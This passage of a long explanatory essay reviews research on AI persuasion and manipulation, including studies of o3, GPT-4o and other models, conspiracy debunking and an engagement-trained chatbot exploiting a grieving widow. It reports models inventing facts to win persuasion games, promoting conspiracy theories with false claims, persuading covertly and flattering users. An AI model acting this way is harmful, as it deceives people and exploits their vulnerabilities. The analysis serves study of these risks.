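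With human targets, o3 succeeded more often than people did in all four comparisons, but the two differences in the hidden condition (51% against 34%, and 43% against 37%) could easily be due to chance. In the revealed condition, the difference in the second experiment is more reliable. The difference in the third (94% against 54%) falls just short of significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051).

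The samples were small because Moore and colleagues discarded many games. In the second experiment, they collected 413 games and dropped 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned values. In the third, they dropped 52 and 224 of 422 games for similar reasons, which removed more than 70% of o3's games. Targets made their first choice before the conversation, so o3 can't have caused those mismatches. However, its 94% success rate is based on only 18 games, of which it won 17.

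Adding the mismatched games back makes o3's lead over human persuaders clearer, even when the targets' minds were hidden in the third experiment. But some targets in those games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start and so needed no persuasion.

### Does persuasion need a model of the other person?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. It won half of the hidden games in the second experiment, although it asked an average of only 0.4 questions about what the target knew or wanted. The researchers calculated that the bot, given the same disclosures, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. Human persuaders would also have won only 2% of their games with the bot as the target, although they persuaded 34% of their real targets.

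In the second experiment, the human targets never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, so that gap doesn't mean they were gullible. In about a fifth of games they chose a different proposal that was just as good by their assigned values, and in another fifth they chose a better one. When two proposals tied, the bot stuck with the one it had preferred first, while a person might switch to oblige the persuader, which makes some of the persuaders' success less impressive than it sounds.

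In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what the target cared about, and o3 made things up. In a game about ocean energy, it promised that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. In another, it claimed that reefs around the turbines would raise biodiversity by at least 20%. Neither figure was in the game, and the targets couldn't check them. Inventing facts doesn't require much insight into the listener, and it is closer to manipulation than to persuasion. These wins are therefore weak evidence of how well o3 would have done if it had been honest.

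Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded partly by flooding the conversation with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. In both experiments with human targets, the number of different facts disclosed didn't reliably predict success, and in the second one, longer messages were associated with less success. With so few games, though, they could have missed a real effect.

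There are also reasons to doubt that o3 lacks planning theory of mind altogether. Language models learn from conversations in which people usually volunteer relevant information, but the bot never did. The program that interpreted messages for the bot also missed 8 of the 34 disclosures that a human rater found in a check of 74 messages. Human persuaders did better with the same bot, so its limitations can't fully explain o3's poorer results unless they handicapped o3 more. Moore and colleagues accept that poor planning or memory could produce the same failure.

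Even if o3 has no such ability, other models might. GPT-5, a later model, was better than people at giving characters false beliefs by arranging what they saw, so it may not repeat o3's mistakes in MindGames.

I think the experiments show only that a persuader can often succeed without working out what the other person knows and wants. They don't show that such knowledge is useless. In the third experiment, o3 succeeded in 17 of 18 games when it could see its targets' survey answers, compared with 10 of 23 when it couldn't. That gain is not statistically significant if the mismatched games are included, and the smaller gain in the second experiment (from 51% to 66%) could be chance. But the evidence is strongest in the games against the bot, where knowing the target's mind raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%.

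### A profile can replace the questions

MindGames requires finding out what the target knows and wants, and working out which facts would change the target's choice. o3 was poor at the first task but good at the second, so someone else could do the first for it.

Suppose the diocese has three plans for Joan's church, and a chatbot has to win her support for one of them. If it knows nothing about her, it has to ask what the church means to her, and she may not tell it. But if a company gives it a file showing that she goes for the choir and promised her late husband she would keep going, the chatbot can point out that its plan keeps the choir and leave out that another plan would keep the choir and repair the roof. Joan would not be safer if the chatbot were bad at drawing people out, because with the file it doesn't need to.

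However, the profile has to be accurate. In the first two experiments, the revealed values were correct because the researchers had assigned them. Real profiles are much less reliable, as the weak results of Peng and colleagues' digital twins suggest.

A message based on the wrong profile can be less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals in which some participants received messages personalised for somebody else. These did worse than generic appeals in both studies. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first.

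### What happened to a famous result

In one of the best-known tests of personalisation, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

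People who debated GPT-4 when it had six facts about them had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without those facts. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22% compared with a human, a difference that could have been chance. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when given the same facts, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

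It is unclear whether personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive. Only the personalised version clearly beat humans, but measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other. The original article reported a significant difference between them (p = 0.04). The *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, revised that value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. The personalised version still raised the odds by an estimated 49% over the ordinary one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or with none.

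Salvi and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in style between the arguments of the personalised and ordinary versions. They suspect, but didn't test, that GPT-4 used the personal data to choose which issues to raise. That would be much like choosing which facts to disclose in MindGames.

Pooling studies hasn't settled the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

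### Seventy-seven thousand conversations about politics

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults, enough to detect even small effects. Participants chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

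The studies tested three ways of personalising. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it to the model's instructions. The other two used this information, along with age, gender, education, party, ideology and how much the issue mattered to the person, to train the model or to choose its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

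Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
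| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The program in the fourth row had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change people's ratings. At each turn, the language model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. It resembles the operator of Joan's church app, who knows that a Saturday evening message raises attendance but not why. On models that companies had already trained extensively, the technique added only about 0.6 points.

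Two of the strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested depend on attention to the listener. Deep canvassing means drawing out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing means connecting the proposal to that person's core values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The models may have carried out these strategies badly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI persuades mainly by understanding people.

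The instruction to use facts and evidence persuaded people most, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. When given this instruction, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

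This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised. Participants may have weighed each claim or been impressed by how many there were.

Many of the claims were inaccurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers suspect that the errors were a side effect and did not cause the extra persuasion. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

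### When knowing the person helps

Fitting an argument to someone helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy and two kinds of voter in equal numbers. Each kind moves 10 points when it hears the argument that suits it and 6 when it hears the other. Sending everyone the same argument moves voters by 8 points on average. If a system picks the right argument for a proportion a of voters, the average is

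10a + 6(1 − a) = 6 + 4a

A perfect system would gain 2 points over the generic message. A system that was right 60% of the time would gain 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found, and one that was right less than half the time would do worse than the generic message, as the misdirected donation appeals did. If one argument worked better on everybody, even perfect knowledge of each voter would add nothing.

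The kind of data affects how often the system is right. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that GPT-4 gained no advantage from demographic attributes, even when given more of them. Such attributes reveal little about what an individual thinks. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that ChatGPT could shift attitudes and intended behaviour with messages fitted to psychological traits, such as personality and moral concerns.

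In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that their null result came from testing one model, prompted in one way, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

Better data can't explain everything, though, because participants in the 2025 study had explained their opinions in their own words and personalisation still added less than half a point. The conversational format may be part of the reason. People tell the AI what they think as they go along, so the "non-personalised" version also learns about them. An AI with nine minutes can also use both arguments instead of guessing which one will work, since most people probably ignore an argument that doesn't suit them.

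MindGames with the bot was different because an extra fact could lose the game. Knowing the target's mind mattered partly because the persuader had to know what not to mention. The same may be true when the target holds a sacred value, like the settlers who became angrier when a peace deal included money. A chatbot that listed every advantage of selling Joan's church might mention the price, which could anger her.

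Studies also differ in what they count as persuasion. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Personalisation could therefore appear to help in a study that measures how convincing a message sounds, but not in one that measures opinions or donations.

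All these experiments test whether a profile improves the message, but a campaign could also use profiles to decide whom to contact. Suppose one voter in ten has a 20% chance of changing sides after hearing from the campaign, and the rest have a 2% chance. If the campaign contacts 1,000 voters at random, it should win over about 38. Fitting the message to each voter might raise everyone's chances by a tenth, for a total of about 42. If the campaign kept the generic message but used profiles to choose 1,000 voters, half of whom had the 20% chance, it would win over about 110.

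People differ in how far their views move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, though they had more room to move. To compare messages fairly, the researchers assigned issues and conversations at random, so the 0.43 points exclude any benefit a campaign would get from choosing its audience.

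## How far can AI systems change what people believe?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure it using ratings from 0 to 100 and a control group, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their study of 76,977 British adults.

The control group is needed because ratings also change for other reasons. Suppose average support for a new tax rises from 40 to 52 among people who hear a chatbot argue for it, and from 40 to 43 in the control group, perhaps because a newspaper praised the tax that morning. The chatbot's average effect is then 52 − 43 = 9 points. It could have moved everyone by 9 points, or moved one person in ten by 90 points and nobody else.

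The points also measure different things in different studies. Agreement with a tax depends on what a person thinks it would do and on what she wants. Researchers who study conspiracy theories usually ask how sure people are that a claim is true, so a rating of 55 is close to a credence of 0.55.

Some studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's ratings are. Dividing by the standard deviation helps to compare studies that use different scales, but it can mislead when one study's ratings are less spread out than another's. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.1 points, or 1.06 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar drop of 11.6 points, but this was only 0.57 standard deviations. Participants in the first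 study had all picked a theory they were unsure about, so their ratings started close together, which made a similar change look larger.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either a human or one of several recent AI models, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

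The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
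| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and reread their old conversations alongside what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the 1-point improvement in their persuasiveness could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first four rows had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

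The evidence suggests that the AI won because it could write more, faster, rather than because it understood people better. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words in 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Even at human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after coaching.

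Slowing the AI down also cut the number of checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

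Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than the number of claims. Participants also felt less understood by the slower AI, though this drop was only about half as big as the drop in how much they felt they had learned. If making more claims did make the AI more persuasive, it may be because, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. An AI could then get much of the benefit of knowing what a listener thinks without actually knowing it.

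Human persuaders gained no measurable advantage from paying attention to the listener either. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But they chose their own approach, so we can't tell how they would have done with another one.

### From opinions to money

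In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Most of its advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. The canvassers might have done better face to face. It is also easier to give away part of a pound a researcher has just handed you than to set up a monthly payment.

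A donation doesn't show that a belief has changed. The donor may have thought for years that the charity does good work, and given only because somebody asked. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it found that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. So the conversation that most changes Joan's opinion of a plan for her church may not be the one most likely to get her to sign a petition about it.

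### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

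In the earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but in the newer study about 14% remained after five to ten months. So persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, though the studies used different models and topics.

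A shift of 1.9 points is small for one person, but it came from a single conversation, and people talk to chatbots every day. Nobody knows yet whether more conversations on the same subject would add to the effect or only restore what had faded.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation, and their partner could stay on the subject. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in that setting by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

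Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The size of the covert effect depends on how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued. Suppose only one user in ten ever mentioned the policy, and the covert argument worked on those users as well as the open conversation did. The average shift would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly what the experiment found. The average would be the same if everybody had mentioned the policy and the argument had worked only a tenth as well. But if a chatbot steered conversations towards the policy, we should expect a much larger effect in the first case than in the second.

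Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for people who want help with a spreadsheet, but it is less reassuring for people who go to a chatbot to talk about politics. Results on one economic policy also don't show how those people would respond on immigration or abortion. The openly persuasive conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade before the researchers measured it.

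Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching the voter, which a better argument doesn't reduce.

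Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world, because if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we ought to be able to see it working. This is a fair challenge, but the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election, and without a control group nobody could tell it apart from the effects of everything else that happened during the campaign.

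Covert persuasion can work much better when the subject is certain to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue to keep after the experiment. When a chatbot was free to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, substantially more than when those books only had favourable placement. Participants were there to choose a book, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to mention books. Most participants also probably had no firm preference to overcome.

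### Arguing for conspiracy theories and against them

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reductions lasted. These were established theories, such as those about chemtrails and the Illuminati, so the AI could draw on decades of counterarguments.

*Just the Facts* tested which parts of such a conversation matter. The effect persisted when the AI gave facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, and when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. When the AI's replies were about half as long, the conversation very probably kept at least half its effect. The effect was much smaller only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

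If AI persuades people with facts, we might hope it is better at spreading true beliefs than false ones. To test this, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The study had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

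| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. But arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far.

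Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. With that instruction, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. In the rest, GPT-4o still promoted the theory, but with about 64% of its usual effect.

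Telling a model to be accurate is therefore only a partial safeguard. GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context, much as a winning persuader in MindGames did by withholding B's advantages. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little to correct.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6% of the time. Participants ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. All four models came from leading companies at about the same time, so the difference probably reflects how each company trained its model more than the model's capability.

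The new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least straight away. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19 points on average and left people more sceptical than when they started. But these beliefs were only minutes old, and the researchers had just admitted that the AI had misled people. Someone who has believed a theory for a year and made friends through it may be much harder to correct.

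Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, although private belief changed by about as much as it did when the AI argued against one. A company that tracked beliefs through public posts would therefore miss many of the people the AI had persuaded to believe a theory.

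### When the event is only days old

Conspiracy theories about very recent events are harder to debunk because few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried to debunk such theories after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Their 1,514 participants already believed a conspiracy theory about one of these events.

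New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that participants who talked to the researchers' chatbot, DebunkBot, for just under seven minutes became about 7 points less confident in conspiracy theories than the control group. A fact sheet with 15 referenced items had a fifth to a seventh of that effect. When there was a second attempt on Trump's life two months after the first shooting, people who had talked to DebunkBot had about half the odds of believing that the authorities would hide the truth about it. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

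Facts may need to address a person's own doubts to be persuasive, which would explain why the fact sheet was weak even though the persuasion was found to come from facts. DebunkBot could respond to the particular reason someone gave for believing a theory, and a fact sheet can't. When there was little evidence either way, DebunkBot spent more of the conversation warning people against jumping to conclusions and asking them to question their own evidence. The comparison doesn't prove that responding to people's doubts made the difference, because a seven-minute conversation also holds their attention better than a list does.

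### Do these results reach conviction?

In the study of 3,996 people, the researchers asked participants for a theory they were uncertain about, so participants started out about 55% sure of it. This was a sensible way to compare arguments for and against, but it means the results concern people with no strong view to defend. Although DebunkBot's participants did believe their theories, those theories were recent.

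Elections are a harder test of AI persuasion. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election. In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points. About one in 25 US respondents changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 10 in Canada and Poland. A third of the US effect remained a month later. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* adds that even people with strong partisan identities moved.

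These results count against the idea that partisans simply ignore facts they don't like. The effect may have been smaller in America because firmer loyalties are harder to shift, but the candidates also differed, and Americans may have already heard most of the arguments about Trump. The researchers did not check how participants voted.

Researchers who had seen ChatGPT shift strongly held beliefs write in *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* (Tech Policy Press) that it still feels too optimistic to expect a single chat to move the people they know who cling to false beliefs.

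Personal decisions may be harder to change than opinions about policy. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults considered a dilemma with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They chose what to do, rated how strongly they believed in their choice, and received an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident. A challenge did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them see the AI as more like a machine and less able to understand emotions, and left them less interested in using it for such conversations again.

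Some participants may have reconsidered even though the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also received only one response to their reasoning, whereas most of the persuasion experiments involved a conversation of several turns. And a dilemma about forgiveness gives an AI little chance to use its main strength, supplying facts, because facts alone can't settle whether to take someone back.

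Other evidence supports the part of the result about agreement. Mediafax's *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, with more than 2,400 participants. Those who received overly approving replies about a conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. The study also tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed the user's side 49% more often than people did. Most persuasion experiments measure how far an AI can move people away from their current views, so they may miss how much ordinary chatbots strengthen those views.

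None of the experiments described here tried to change anyone's faith, or a sacred value of the kind that made settlers angrier when a peace deal included money. Costello and colleagues recorded how religious their participants were and found no reliable link with how much the AI changed their beliefs. But those beliefs were about conspiracy theories, and religious people may hold them quite differently from their religion.

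Suppose a chatbot gives Joan dozens of arguments against the resurrection, and her credence in it falls from 0.90 to 0.78. That 12-point drop would be about the size of the average effect in the conspiracy experiments. A questionnaire straight after the conversation would record the drop but couldn't show whether she would stop going to church or keep going and wait for the doubt to pass.

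## When does modelling a person lead to manipulating them?

If Joan had asked for those arguments against the resurrection, the chatbot would only have been answering her question. Now suppose that a company trained the chatbot to keep people talking, and that during training, mentioning religious users' faith made conversations longer. Joan has been lonely since the choir disbanded. She talks to the chatbot most evenings, and it has her earlier conversations on file. One night, when she types that she is going to bed, it replies that God may not have meant her to be alone tonight. It asks what her husband's favourite hymn was, and she stays for another forty minutes.

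The chatbot has a fairly good model of Joan, which includes her faith, her grief and the time of day when she feels most alone. Whether it has manipulated her depends on which account of manipulation we accept.

### One message, several verdicts

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential account of manipulation, defining it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Joan can read every word of the message, but she doesn't know the reason she got it, which is that such messages prolong conversations. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), argues that the deeper harm of these practices is to people's autonomy rather than their finances. Joan has lost only some sleep, but her own judgement didn't determine how she spent the evening.

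*(Online) manipulation* objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. If the app displayed a notice explaining that it brings up users' faith to keep them talking, Joan might read it, believe it and stay up anyway. The paper proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. On that view, the chatbot could be manipulating Joan because it produces whatever keeps her there, whether or not she has a good reason to stay, and the notice wouldn't change that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

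Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The chatbot's message gives Joan no reason to think she would be better off awake. But some influence that seems acceptable also works without giving new reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions graphic warnings about smoking, which may contain no new information for smokers but don't seem clearly manipulative.

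On a third account, manipulation means exploiting a weakness. Joan's weakness is her loneliness, and her faith gives the chatbot a way to exploit it. But a vicar who visits widows in the evening, because that's when they are loneliest, is also responding to a weakness, so the account needs a way to distinguish exploitation from care.

Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria that a definition for AI systems might use:

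| Criterion | Question about the chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did longer conversations earn it more reward in training? | Yes |
| Intent | Does it mention faith because of the effect, and would it stop if the effect disappeared? | Probably, but this needs testing |
| Covertness | Is Joan unaware of how it is influencing her? | Yes, unless she has seen a notice |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would otherwise have been? | It depends on the comparison |

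A system has intent in this sense if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It doesn't have to be conscious.

Each criterion has problems, and Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or may produce a manipulative message by chance. Harm is especially difficult to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The conversation probably harmed Joan if she would have slept instead, but it may have helped if she would have lain awake grieving. If she had never had the chatbot, she might have spent those evenings on the phone to her daughter.

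### Steering someone against her own values

Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that any values can explain any behaviour, suggest that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. High regret means that she gets much less of what she values than she could have. If Joan values sleep and early prayers far more than late conversations, a chatbot that keeps her up every night is overriding her values, even if it does so openly.

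To apply this definition, we need to know Joan's reward function, but at least three explanations fit her staying up every night. She may be as rational as ever and value these conversations. The chatbot may have taken control of what she does, and this happens to match what she values. Or she may still value sleep, and the chatbot has overridden that preference.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in the evenings, but only the last involves an override. So neither the company nor a critic can use her long conversations alone to prove whether she values them. Each would need a further assumption, such as that people rarely stop caring about sleep within a fortnight.

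The definition also has no natural baseline. If a system could make Joan perfectly rational but doesn't, she ends up with more regret than necessary, which also counts as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would want to protect.

Even a system designed to serve Joan's values could do better, by its own calculation, if it overrode them. Suppose that her life as she runs it is worth 10 to her. The system could turn her into someone who wants above all to keep a lamp lit in the window. The lamp would hardly interfere with anything else, so her new life would still be worth 9.8 by her old values. But the system gives a 1% probability to the theory that she would then truly value the lamp, which would make her new life worth 100. The expected value of changing her is

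0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.8 = 10.7

which beats leaving her alone. This example assumes that Joan was fully rational to begin with. If she wasn't, the system could also gain by replacing her choices with better ones.

### Making people easier to predict

A system can have an incentive to change people even if nobody at the company that runs it wants it to. Suppose Joan's news app shows her a gardening story and a politics story each morning, and is rewarded for predicting which one she will click. She picks gardening 60% of the time, and nothing about the day helps predict her choice. The app's best strategy is to predict gardening every time, which is right 60% of the time.

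The app also controls which stories she sees. If it shows her dull political stories until she loses interest in politics and picks gardening 90% of the time, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time. The app has become much more accurate without learning anything new about her.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate these two ways of improving a prediction:

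PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Here φ is the old system and θ is the new one. PR(θ) is the new system's error rate once it is in use. R(φ, θ) is the error rate it would have if people behaved as they did under the old system, and R(θ, θ) is its error rate after it has changed their behaviour. In Joan's case, this gives 0.1 = 0.4 + (0.1 − 0.4). The first term measures learning, which can't reduce the error below 0.4, and the term in brackets measures steering.

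Steering people improves a company's predictions only as far as the company can change their behaviour. If the app could shift at most 5% of Joan's choices, its accuracy could not rise above 65%. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power to change behaviour, and competition reduces that power.

An ordinary accuracy check wouldn't reveal what the app had done, because the app would predict gardening with 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that it becomes hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, the users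 have changed on their own, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

None of this shows that a particular app steers its users. A program trained once on old records can't learn to steer people from them, because its predictions had no effect on those records. It would have to learn from the results of its own choices, for example through repeated experiments on users. Many companies reward their programs for clicks rather than accurate predictions, but that can create a similar incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender designed to maximise long-term reward has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

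### Which Bob should decide?

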